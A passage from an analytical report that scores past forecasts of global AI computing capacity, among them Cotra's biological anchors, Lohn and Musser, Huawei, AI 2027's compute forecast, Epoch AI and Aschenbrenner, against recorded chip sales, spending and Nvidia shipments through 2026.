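Memory size probably explains much of the rest. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, so loading Kimi K2.6 in 4 bits would leave 140 gigabytes for everything else. Based on Epoch AI's figures for shorter prompts, each 128,000-token request needs a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes, so the eight H100s could hold about 31 such requests, or four per chip. A rack of GB300s has 20.7 terabytes and could hold about 4,500, or 62 per chip. Memory capacity alone would give the GB300 a 16-fold advantage per chip on this model.

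Li combines the index with chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. If no chips retired, the added chips must have had about 2.3 times as much agent capacity per H100e as the existing stock, since (4.6 − 1) / (2.6 − 1) ≈ 2.3.

Six months earlier, Epoch AI had concluded that inference capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, in line with computing power. It assumed that all the chips were in 72-chip racks and did not model communication between chips separately, so its estimate could not include the gain from replacing eight-chip servers with racks, which the new index includes.

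Real tests also show a large gap between chip generations. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models and hardware, replays recorded sessions of coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that, in Nvidia's results, a GB300 sustained 57.5 agents and an H200 sustained 1.4. The ratio of 41 is well above the index's 25, even though the H200 has more and faster memory than the H100. It is therefore fairly certain that the newer chips perform better, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the model, the workload and the required speed.

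Inference capacity also depends on equipment other than the chips. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius added a shared storage layer to a server with eight B300s so that it could reuse earlier work, and the server's output rose 3.7-fold. Improvements like this can raise inference capacity without any change in the stock, and a forecast of chip production would not include them.

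The index is also a poor guide to training, which, like reading a prompt, processes many tokens in parallel and depends more on arithmetic. The 2.6-fold figure, not the 4.6-fold one, is the right comparison for a forecast in H100e.

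## Forecasts made before 2024

Before 2024, few forecasters tried to predict how much AI computing power the world would have. Analysts forecast Nvidia's shipments of H100s, and chip companies forecast the size of their market in dollars. Most of the best-known work was instead about how much computation a single training run could use, which depends on the price of computation and how much one developer can spend.

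In *Computing 2030*, released in 2021, the Chinese technology company Huawei predicted that the world's AI computing power would grow 500-fold from 2020 to 2030, to more than 100 ZFLOPS. One ZFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second, or about a million H100e if Huawei counted 16-bit operations. On that assumption, the forecast was for growth from about 0.2 million H100e to 100 million. At a constant rate of 1.9-fold a year, the stock would have reached 4.5 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it was actually about 20 million. If recent growth continues, the stock will pass 100 million in 2027, three years earlier than Huawei predicted.

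Huawei's error was in the growth rate, and the company was slow to correct it. *Huawei: AI computing power to increase 500 times by 2030* (Ma, 2023) reported the same forecast in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Huawei has also published a much higher forecast for 2030, 864 ZFLOPS at 16 bits, or 4,000 times the 2020 level. That forecast implies about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, which is much closer to the actual stock.

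### Cotra's biological anchors report

The most influential forecast of how much computation a single training run could use was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much would be needed to train an AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, partly by comparison with the human brain. She then estimated when a developer could afford that much. The table lists her hardware assumptions, as summarized by Hadshar in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* and by Epoch AI.

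| Input | Cotra's assumption in 2020 | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | roughly 1 to 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Price of computation | halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall | halved in about 2 years from 2023 to 2025 |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | roughly $300 million to $600 million |
| Growth of that cost after 2025 | doubles every 2 years | too early to judge |
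| Ceiling on that cost | 1% of the largest economy's GDP | not yet tested |

Cotra underestimated operations per dollar mainly because her starting level was too low. She based it on the V100 chip, which rented for about $1 an hour, and assumed that training would use a third of its rated speed. In 2022 she raised her 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The newer A100 did two to three times as much work per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's rated speed. Together, these corrections multiply the estimate by 6 to 13, enough to explain the whole revision.

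The record in the table is a rough calculation. A B200 that costs $37,200 and runs for three years at half its 16-bit speed performs about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. Including the rest of the data center lowers the result to 0.9 × 10¹⁸ under the same assumptions, based on Epoch AI's estimate of about 700,000 H100e and $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100e, for the New Carlisle site Amazon built for Anthropic. Cotra's original figure was therefore two to eight times too low, while her revised one was somewhat too high, or about right for developers who train in 8 bits.

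Her spending forecast erred in the other direction. Spending on the largest run had to double every six months to rise from about $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025. The largest known run by 2025 was for xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At the H100's cost per operation, the run would have cost around $300 million for the chips alone and $530 million with the rest of the data center. Epoch AI also estimates that xAI's Colossus contained more than $7 billion of hardware in June 2025. Using that hardware for three months of a three-year life would cost about $580 million, which is similar to the first figure for the full data center.

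These two errors almost canceled. At 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶ operations, very close to the estimate for Grok 4. Cotra's 2022 revision made the price more accurate, but combining it with the original budget would have overestimated the largest run about eightfold. She also said that year, though, that the fall in technology stocks had made a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely.

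Cotra based her forecasts for later years on how much money companies could raise. She thought that by 2040 a large technology company could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project to train transformative AI, including about $100 billion on the final run. She based her ceiling of 1% of GDP on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP over five years, and the Apollo program, which cost about 3.6% over its four peak years. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of American GDP in 2021 at $233 billion. No single run has cost close to that much, but the whole industry spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025.

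Overall, Cotra's hardware assumptions did well. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she was also close on spending and price, and her median date for transformative AI, 2050, was late mostly because she assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year. A later estimate was 200%.

Forecasters who answered similar questions two years later did worse. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions. About 30 of them answered the questions on computing. According to Hadshar, their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, a figure already exceeded by 2023. Many had multiplied current costs, which seemed stuck around $10 million, by a modest amount.

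They were also too pessimistic about prices. Their median for 2024 was equivalent to 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, and by 2023 an Epoch AI estimate was outside their 90% range. Their forecasts differed from Cotra's partly because the question was about retail prices without bulk discounts. But many participants also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, and some predicted future prices higher than those already available.

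### Lohn and Musser on cost and chip supply

Cotra projected the growth of training runs, while others asked when that growth would have to stop. *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started from OpenAI's 2018 finding that the computation used in the largest runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing nearly twelvefold a year.

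Lohn and Musser's first argument was about cost. At Google's cloud prices, a training run on this trend would have cost $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost about $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, and by June 2026 more than US GDP. If the price of computation halved every two years, the cost would still reach GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at most, and might already have broken.

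Growth in training computation did slow, as they predicted. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the computation that the trend predicted for its release date, and Epoch AI finds growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4 used around one three-thousandth of what the trend implied for the end of 2025. Costs also grew much more slowly than the trend required. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the $4.6 million that Lohn and Musser thought likely for GPT-3 would grow to about $370 million in 2025, in line with the estimates for Grok 4.

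Even after the trend ended, growth was much greater than Lohn and Musser seem to have expected. They predicted that progress would depend more on better algorithms and less on larger training runs. Their example of an extremely large model had 100 trillion parameters and would need 83,000 A100s for a year, at a cost of over $2 billion, which they thought a national government could afford. Those chips would perform about 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Three and a half years later, a private company used slightly more operations to train Grok 4, at well under half the price.

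Their second argument was about the supply of chips, which they estimated in four steps:

1. The industry shipped 123 million GPUs of all kinds in the second quarter of 2021. Nvidia's share was 15%, or about 75 million a year.
2. Data centers brought in 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so Lohn and Musser assumed that they received 37% of its GPUs, or 28 million.
3. Nvidia had about 80% of the market for data-center accelerators, which gave a total of 35 million a year.
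4. At 163 trillion operations per second each, three years' output of these chips would have to run for three years to train the model that the trend predicted for December 2025.

The estimate of 35 million was far too high. An A100 is about 0.32 H100e, so 35 million A100s a year would be 11 million H100e, while recorded sales in 2022 were 0.28 million. The main error was in the second step. Data-center chips cost many times as much as gaming chips, so they make up a much larger share of revenue than of units. Lohn and Musser acknowledged this in a footnote but argued that precision didn't matter, because even ten times as many chips would delay the breaking point by only a year.

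That defense works for the 3.4-month trend. With one-fortieth as many chips, the breaking point would have come about 18 months earlier, which strengthens their conclusion. But the overestimate made chips look much more plentiful than they were. The 83,000 A100s in their example were 0.2% of the annual supply they assumed, but equal to about 9% of the computing power actually sold in 2022.

Lohn and Musser also assumed that annual output would stay constant, but recorded sales grew about 46-fold from 2022 to 2025. By 2025 the industry was selling 13 million H100e a year, slightly more than the 11 million they had assumed. Their figure was close for that year because their starting level was too high, which roughly offset the growth they left out.

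### Price-performance trends

Lohn and Musser expected little help from better chips partly because of the number format they used. They calculated that the A100 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than the V100, based on 32-bit speeds and Google's rental prices. At 16 bits, the A100 is rated at 312 trillion operations per second and the V100 at 125 trillion, so at those rental prices the A100 offered about 2.1 times as many operations per dollar.

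In a larger study later that year, *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022) examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, mostly made for graphics. They found that 32-bit operations per second per dollar had doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), almost exactly as Cotra had assumed. For 26 GPUs commonly used in AI research, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the difference was not statistically significant, and they suspected that AI researchers had simply started buying better GPUs. They settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years and considered anything below two years implausible.

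Later chips fit this trend fairly well. Based on Epoch AI's price figures, a GB200 bought in late 2024 gave about 2.7 times as much computing power per dollar as an A100. The trend implied about a threefold gain over the roughly four years between the two chips.

Data that extend beyond 2021 suggest a somewhat faster trend for AI work. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-center chips has doubled every 1.44 years at 16 bits and every 1.69 years at 32 bits, while release prices have doubled every 5.1 years. Together, these rates imply that price-performance has doubled about every 2.0 years at 16 bits and every 2.5 years at 32 bits. The 2022 estimate was therefore accurate for the format it measured but slightly too slow for the formats AI developers use.

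Epoch AI estimates a still faster rate for the chips actually bought from 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years. However, it rates each chip in that chip's most favorable number format, so the estimate includes Blackwell's 4-bit gains.

### From spending to a number of chips

Even a perfect forecast of the largest training run would have given little idea of the size of the stock. If 10 million H100e ran throughout 2025 at half their 16-bit speed, they performed about 300 times as many operations as Grok 4's training required. Predicting the flow of chips requires a forecast of what the whole industry will spend on them:

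flow in H100e = spending on chips ÷ price per H100e

According to Epoch AI's data, spending on AI chips was about $39 billion in 2023, in 2025 dollars. The industry sold 1.3 million H100e that year, so the average price was about $30,000 per H100e. If spending had then doubled every two years and the price had halved every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed for the period after 2025, spending in 2025 would have been $78 billion and the price $30,000 ÷ 2^(2/2.5), or about $17,200. At that price, $78 billion would have bought 4.5 million H100e.

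The table repeats the calculation with other assumptions. The forecasters made their spending assumptions for the largest run, so applying them to the whole industry is only illustrative.

| Spending | Price per H100e | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubles every 8.4 years (superforecasters) | halves every 4.1 years | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Doubles every 2 years (Cotra, after 2025) | halves every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
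| Doubles every 6 months (Cotra, before 2025) | halves every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 6.9 | 36 |
| Actual: $39 billion, $120 billion, $196 billion | halves every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 5.3 | 11 |
| Record | | 1.3 | 5.3 | 13 |

*Yearly flow, in millions of H100e.*

Spending matters far more than price in these forecasts. A forecaster who knew how much buyers would spend could have used Cotra's price assumption and come within about 15% of actual sales in 2025. With the wrong spending path, the same price assumption gives between a third and nearly three times actual sales. No constant growth rate would have matched actual spending, which tripled in 2024 and then grew by about 60% in 2025.

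## Forecasts of 2024 and 2025 against the record

By 2024, Nvidia's accounts already showed the jump in spending that earlier forecasts had missed. Forecasters still had to estimate how long it would last and how quickly factories could expand, and several now projected the supply of AI chips directly. The most detailed projection is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario. Dean expected the world's stock to grow tenfold between March 2025 and the end of 2027, from 10 million to 100 million H100e.

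### How AI 2027's compute forecast works

Dean treated each year's production as the product of two quantities:

production in H100e = area of AI silicon × computing power per unit of area

He measured area in H100-sized chips and expected it to grow 1.65-fold a year. He expected computing power per unit of area, which he called chip efficiency, to grow 1.35-fold a year. Multiplying these rates gives 2.23, which he rounded to 2.25 and also used as the growth rate of the stock.

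Dean took the growth factor of 1.35 a year in computing power per unit of chip area from Epoch AI's historical trend and checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin GPU to perform six times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100, on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is 2.5 times as much computing power per unit of area, about the same as three years of growth at 1.35.

The 1.65 comes from advanced packaging and HBM, which Dean expected to limit output through 2027, rather than logic wafers. Capacity for both had reportedly expanded 2.5-fold in 2024, but suppliers planned much slower growth after that. TSMC had announced 1.6-fold growth a year for packaging, and SK Hynix projected the same growth in demand for HBM. Dean expected both to beat these figures, with capacity doubling every year. He then divided by 1.2, because newer chips are harder to package and need taller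 memory stacks, to get about 1.65.

A small part of the 2027 figure depends on events in the scenario. In *AI 2027*, AI systems help design specialized inference chips that year, which raises average efficiency to 2.4 times the H100's instead of 2.2. At 2.2 times, production in 2027 would be about 55 million H100e instead of 60 million.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
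| Chip efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.66 | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Area, in millions of H100-sized chips | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| Projected production | 2 | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Recorded sales | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13.8 | about 30 | |
| Projected stock at year's end | 4 | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Recorded stock at year's end | 1.6 | 6.8 | 20.6 | about 50 | |

*Production, sales and stock in millions of H100e. The recorded figures for 2026 assume that sales keep growing at their trend since 2024.*

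The recorded figures include the correction to Amazon's Trainium2 and a fuller count for the end of 2025. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total for the five largest designers. That total is therefore about 4.5 million, somewhat more than the rough figure of 4 million given earlier.

### Production from 2023 to 2025

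The entries for 2023 and 2024 were estimates of past years, and the one for 2023 was about 50% too high. Almost all of the error came from overestimating chips made by companies other than Nvidia. Dean estimated that Nvidia had shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023 and that this was about 60% of the market, which left 0.8 million for everyone else, mainly Google. The figures in Epoch AI's quarterly data are 1.1 million for Nvidia and only 0.2 million for Google. The 2023 data omit Amazon, AMD and Huawei, but those companies are unlikely to account for the 0.6 million difference, since they sold only about 1.2 million in 2024, when the market was four times as large.

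The 2024 forecast was nearly right, both in total and for Nvidia and others separately. The forecast was 3 million H100e from Nvidia and 2 million from others, and recorded sales were 3.3 million and 1.9 million.

The high figure for 2023 made growth in 2024 look slower than it was. By Dean's numbers, production grew 2.5-fold that year, so a projection of about 2.2-fold a year looked like a mild slowdown. The recorded growth was fourfold, or about threefold if only Nvidia and Google are counted to avoid the gaps in the 2023 data.

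In 2025, the first year that was mostly a real forecast, the industry sold 13.8 million H100e, and the projection of 11 million was 20% too low. The projection probably underestimated total silicon area rather than chip efficiency. A Blackwell GPU has 2.5 times the computing power of an H100 on about twice the silicon, so it is about 1.25 times as efficient, close to the projected average of 1.22. If the average chip sold in 2025 matched that projection, the industry sold the equivalent of 11.3 million H100-sized chips, rather than the projected 9 million. The same calculation gives 5.8 million for 2024. On these figures, silicon area nearly doubled in 2025, which is the growth Dean had expected before he divided by 1.2 to account for manufacturing difficulty.

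The forecast was closer to the record for the stock than for production. It projected a stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, 13% below the recorded 20.6 million. But the projection included 4 million H100e from 2023 and earlier, compared with 1.6 million in the record, and this surplus offset part of the shortfall in new chips. The period after the forecast came out provides a stricter test. From the end of March to the end of December 2025, the projected stock rose by 8 million H100e and the recorded stock by about 11 million.

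Simple extrapolation would have been less accurate, though. The recorded stock grew 4.3-fold in 2024, and the same growth in 2025 would have brought it to 29 million. Epoch AI's older trend for Nvidia chips, 2.3-fold a year, would have brought it to 16 million.

### Older chips and a different yardstick

Some of these differences could be due to definitions. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, while the *AI 2027* stock includes earlier chips. *AI 2027* also measures chips by total processing performance instead of 8-bit operations, and leaves out any chip that scores below 4,000, just under the A100's score.

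Older chips can't explain much of the gap at the end of 2023. The forecast included 2 million H100e left over from before 2023. Recorded sales in 2022 were 0.28 million H100e, so about 1.7 million, equivalent to more than 5 million A100s, would have to date from 2021 or earlier. Nvidia began shipping the A100 in June 2020 and sold only about 0.7 million in 2022. Google's older TPUs would add some capacity, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

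The error more likely came from earlier estimates. Dean compared his figures with ranges that Epoch AI had published in 2024 for the start of that year: 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each for Meta and Microsoft, and 400,000 to 1.4 million each for Google and Amazon. The midpoints add up to about 2.6 million for the four companies. According to Epoch AI's later data, only 1.6 million had been sold worldwide since the start of 2022, so the low ends of those ranges were closer.

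The difference in measures has little effect on the comparison for 2025, because two corrections partly offset each other. Counting by total processing performance would add about 1.9 million H100e to the recorded stock for GB300s sold by the end of the year. Applying the threshold of 4,000 would remove about 0.9 million H100e by excluding the TPU v5e, the H20 and Amazon's first Trainium. The recorded stock would rise from 20.6 million to about 21.6 million H100e, and the forecast would be 17% too low instead of 13%.

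The choice between chips sold and chips in operation matters more. Chips sold are the better comparison because the projected stock is built up from yearly production. Against Epoch AI's estimate of 16 million H100e in operation, the forecast would have been 12% too high.

The forecast's measured error also depends on when it was checked. Against the total of 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's first announcement, the forecast was up to 20% too high. The forecast's 13% shortfall is small enough that another revision like those for Google's and Amazon's chips could remove it, but Nvidia's higher count of Blackwells and the designers missing from the database suggest that the true stock was larger.

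### Has the stock passed 40 million?

Dean projected 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, and the industry had almost certainly sold that many by early December. The total was a little over 30 million in the middle of the year, after sales of 11 or 12 million in the first half. Even if sales had stayed at that rate, the total would have reached 40 million around the middle of November.

Sales kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65% more than in the second, and that their combined computing power doubled because Google was switching to more powerful chips. SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026) reports that Nvidia expected its total revenue to rise from $96 billion to $108 billion in one quarter. If the trend since 2024 has held, the world's stock passed 40 million around the beginning of October and will be about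 50 million at the end of the year.

By the measure used in *AI 2027*, the stock would reach 40 million even earlier. If Nvidia kept its two-thirds share in the first half of 2026 and sold mostly GB300s, the stock was already around 37 million in June. Counting only running chips would put the date later. If chips enter use one quarter after they are sold, the number in operation will reach 40 million at about the end of December, as projected. If they take two quarters, it will be a little over 30 million then.

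Surveys of data centers can't establish the size of the installed stock. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the sites tracked by Epoch AI represent about 12 million H100e, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed computing power. These figures imply a world total of about 44 million H100e for July, but some of the sites were still under construction, so the calculation mixes planned and installed capacity.

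Chip efficiency has improved more slowly than Dean expected, but higher production has more than made up for it. His table has average efficiency rising from 1.22 to 1.64 in 2026 as better chips arrive. He was about right that Rubin would enter mass production in late 2026, but that was too late to affect most of the year's sales. Nvidia was still selling mostly Blackwells, so the efficiency of its chips has probably stayed near 1.25. At that level, 30 million H100e requires about 24 million H100-sized chips, 50% more than the 16 million he projected.

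The forecast of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 also looks slightly low. To reach it, the stock would have to double from 50 million. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, expects revenue to grow about 70% in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, and said supply limits that figure, according to SiliconANGLE. If the whole industry's chip revenue grows 70% and a dollar buys no more computing power than in 2026, sales will be 51 million H100e and the stock will just reach 100 million. If chips become 30% more cost-effective, their usual yearly gain according to Epoch AI, sales will be about 66 million and the stock about 116 million.

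Epoch AI's expectation for 2026 was a little too high. In May, it wrote that the stock would probably grow about as much as in 2025, when it tripled, and gave a wider estimate of two to three times. A stock of 50 million at the end of the year would mean growth of about 2.4 times.

### Spending, power and owners

The forecast was too low for both chips and spending, but the error was larger for spending. Dean projected $600 billion of spending on AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026, a year earlier than Dean had forecast.

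Each dollar has bought less computing power than the forecast implied. The forecast of $600 billion for 25 million H100e works out to $24,000 each, while the actual $1 trillion for about 30 million works out to $33,000. The comparison is rough because companies pay for land, buildings and power equipment well before the chips arrive, so when spending is growing fast, a year's spending looks high relative to that year's chips. Even so, it suggests that a forecaster who knew the true level of spending but used the projected cost per H100e would have predicted too many chips.

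Each H100e also uses more power than projected. The forecast was 15 gigawatts for 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 0.83 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e in data centers with a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts, or 1.1 kilowatts each. OpenAI's chips were mostly Blackwells by then, so the world average was probably no lower.

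Errors for individual companies were larger than for the total. Adding Dean's projected purchases for 2025 to his estimates for the end of 2024 gives about 4 million H100e for Google, 2.7 million for Meta and 1.5 million for xAI. Epoch AI's later estimates are about 5 million for Google, 2.3 million for Meta and 0.6 million for xAI. Dean had assumed that xAI would spend around $30 billion on AI servers in 2025, as it had announced. His estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2024 was 460,000 H100e, compared with Epoch AI's 386,000.

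### Epoch AI's 2024 report on scaling

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (August 2024) examined whether shortages of power, chips or data, or delays in moving data between chips, would stop training runs from growing. The researchers expected chip production to grow by 30% to 100% a year, in line with packaging and memory. They estimated that a developer could devote 20 million to 400 million H100e to training in 2030, with a central estimate of 100 million.

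These figures are easy to mistake for forecasts of the world's stock. The researchers had already subtracted the chips that other developers would use and those that would be busy serving customers, so the stock itself would have to be several times larger. OpenAI offers a rough guide to how much larger. Epoch AI estimates that it used 10% to 15% of the world's running chips at the end of 2025. If the leading developer has a 12% share in 2030 and devotes all of it to training, the three figures imply the following:

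| Chips for training | Implied world stock in 2030 | Growth needed from 50 million at end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 million | 170 million | 1.4× a year |
| 100 million | 830 million | 2.0× a year |
| 400 million | 3.3 billion | 2.9× a year |

The low end requires no growth in sales, since four more years at 30 million a year would bring the stock to 170 million. The central estimate requires growth somewhat slower than the current pace. However, OpenAI split its chips about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research, which includes training. If the leading developer could spare only half its chips in 2030, the central estimate would require growth of 2.4-fold a year, about the same as in 2026.

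The assumption about production has been too cautious so far. Silicon area nearly doubled in 2025, at the top of the forecast range of 30% to 100%, and 2026 looks similar. Dean's 65% was in the middle of that range, and both forecasts relied heavily on announcements from TSMC and the memory makers.

### Aschenbrenner's projections

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), an essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted very rapid progress in AI. It used much less detail about factories and instead extended trends in the size of training clusters and in total AI investment. It projected that the largest cluster would grow tenfold every two years, from about 100,000 H100e in 2024 to 1 million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030.

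The cluster projection has held up so far. By early 2025, xAI was expanding a cluster of 200,000 H100s, according to Dean. At a constant growth rate, the projection implies about 320,000 H100e in the largest cluster at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's Indiana site had around 500,000 by then. xAI planned to expand its Colossus 2 site to about 1.4 million during 2026. The projection for 2030 is much higher than others published since. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected in 2025 that the leading system of 2030 could need two million chips. Each chip would have to equal 50 H100s for the system to reach Aschenbrenner's total.

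He projected industry-wide shipments of 5 to 10 million H100e in 2024, tens of millions in 2026 and about 100 million in 2028. Recorded sales of 5.2 million in 2024 were near the bottom of his range. Sales of about 30 million in 2026 fit his projection for that year, but so would a wide range of other figures. His 2028 figure now looks low, because sales would only have to grow 1.8-fold a year from 30 million in 2026 to reach it.

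Aschenbrenner's investment figures were more specific and turned out to be too low. He projected about $500 billion a year in 2026, while Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate roughly twice that. He underestimated spending two years ahead by more than Dean did the following year, although many readers at the time thought his numbers extravagant.

### Scores

The ratio in the table is the projected value divided by the observed one, so a ratio below 1 means the forecast was too low. Chip quantities are in millions of H100e.

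| Forecast | Date made | Projected | Observed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dean, sales in 2023 (estimate of the past) | April 2025 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Dean, sales in 2024 (estimate of the past) | April 2025 | 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 |
| Dean, sales in 2025 | April 2025 | 11 | 13.8 | 0.80 |
| Dean, stock at end of 2025 | April 2025 | 18 | 20.6 | 0.87 |
| Dean, sales in 2026 | April 2025 | 25 | about 30 (on trend) | 0.8 |
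| Dean, stock at end of 2026 | April 2025 | 40 | about 50 (on trend) | 0.8 |
| Dean, data-center spending in 2026 | April 2025 | $600 billion | nearly $1 trillion (annual rate) | 0.6 |
| Aschenbrenner, sales in 2024 | June 2024 | 5 to 10 | 5.2 | 1.0 to 1.9 |
| Aschenbrenner, largest cluster in 2026 | June 2024 | 1 | 1.4 (planned) | 0.7 |
| Aschenbrenner, AI investment in 2026 | June 2024 | $500 billion | nearly $1 trillion (annual rate) | 0.5 |
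| Epoch AI, one developer's chips for training in 2030 | August 2024 | 100 (20 to 400) | not yet known | |

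## Shipments by Nvidia, Google, Amazon and others

In 2025 Nvidia sold about 8.9 million H100e, nearly two-thirds of the world total. Google's chips made up about a fifth, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei had around 5% each. Forecasts for particular chips and companies were often further off than forecasts for the whole industry.

### Nvidia's chips by generation

The table combines Epoch AI's quarterly estimates with its later totals for the end of 2025. The A800, H800 and H20 are versions that Nvidia made for China.

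| Chip | H100e per chip | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100, A800 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.29 | | |
| H100, H200, H800 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| H20 | 0.15 | | | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| B200 | 2.5 | | | 0.2 | 1.7 |
| B300 | 2.5 | | | | 1.5 |
| All chips | | 0.77 | 1.3 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Computing power, in H100e | | 0.27 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

*Nvidia's sales of AI chips, in millions.*

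In 2024 Nvidia sold three times as many chips as in 2023, and the average chip was about as powerful as before. In 2025 the number of chips sold rose by only about 15%, which understates the growth, because their total computing power rose 2.7-fold. The number of dies rose about 1.9-fold and is a closer measure of what the factories had to make, since a Blackwell chip has two dies and a Hopper has one.

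Each new generation of Nvidia chips quickly overtook the last in sales. Combined sales of H100s and H200s peaked at about 790,000 in the third quarter of 2024 and fell to 127,000 a year later. The B300 first appears in the data in the second quarter of 2025, and it outsold the B200 by more than 50% the next quarter.

### Press forecasts of H100 output

In August 2023 the Financial Times published two forecasts for Nvidia's H100, citing people close to Nvidia and TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* gives the earlier forecast as 550,000 H100s in 2023. Its *Nvidia to Reportedly Triple Output of Compute GPUs in 2024* gives the later one as 500,000 in 2023 and 1.5 to 2 million in 2024.

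Both forecasts were much too low. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s in 2023, or 1.0 million including the H800. It had sold roughly 207,000 H100s by the end of June, so the higher forecast implied sales of another 343,000 in the second half of the year. Nvidia sold about 680,000, about twice as many.

The record is itself an estimate, but Nvidia's revenue would be hard to reconcile with sales of only 550,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes an average price of about $30,700, which puts revenue from the H100 at around $27 billion in 2023. To bring in that much from 550,000 chips, Nvidia would have had to charge about $50,000 for each, while analysts at the time generally put the price between $25,000 and $40,000.

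The 2024 forecast of 1.5 to 2 million was 25% to 44% below the 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold. The Financial Times was right about growth, since its sources said Nvidia planned to at least triple output, and sales roughly tripled from 890,000. The forecast was too low because its starting figure was too low. If it was meant to cover every Hopper chip, it was even further off, because Nvidia also sold almost a million H20s that year.

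Nvidia tripled its output, although Tom's Hardware had warned that this would require more wafers, packaging, memory and servers, and that TSMC was already struggling to meet demand for packaging.

### Checks against Nvidia's own totals

Nvidia disclosed that it had sold 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. These totals limit how far off the yearly figures can be, but they can't be used to check those figures directly because Nvidia didn't break the sales down by year.

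For Hopper, Huang also gave the revenue, $100 billion, which implies a price of $25,000 per chip. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's revenue to these chips. That corresponds to 5 million chips at $25,000 each, too many to round to Huang's 4 million, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Epoch AI therefore assumes average prices closer to $30,000 for most of the period and estimates 4.3 million chips. The revenue figures may differ because Huang rounded heavily, or because some of the $126 billion came from servers and from the L40, a cheaper chip that Epoch AI does not count separately.

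The Blackwell figure matters more for the stock, because closing the 15% gap between Epoch AI's count and Nvidia's would raise the estimate of Nvidia's 2025 sales from 8.9 million to as much as 10 million H100e.

### How the China rules changed the count

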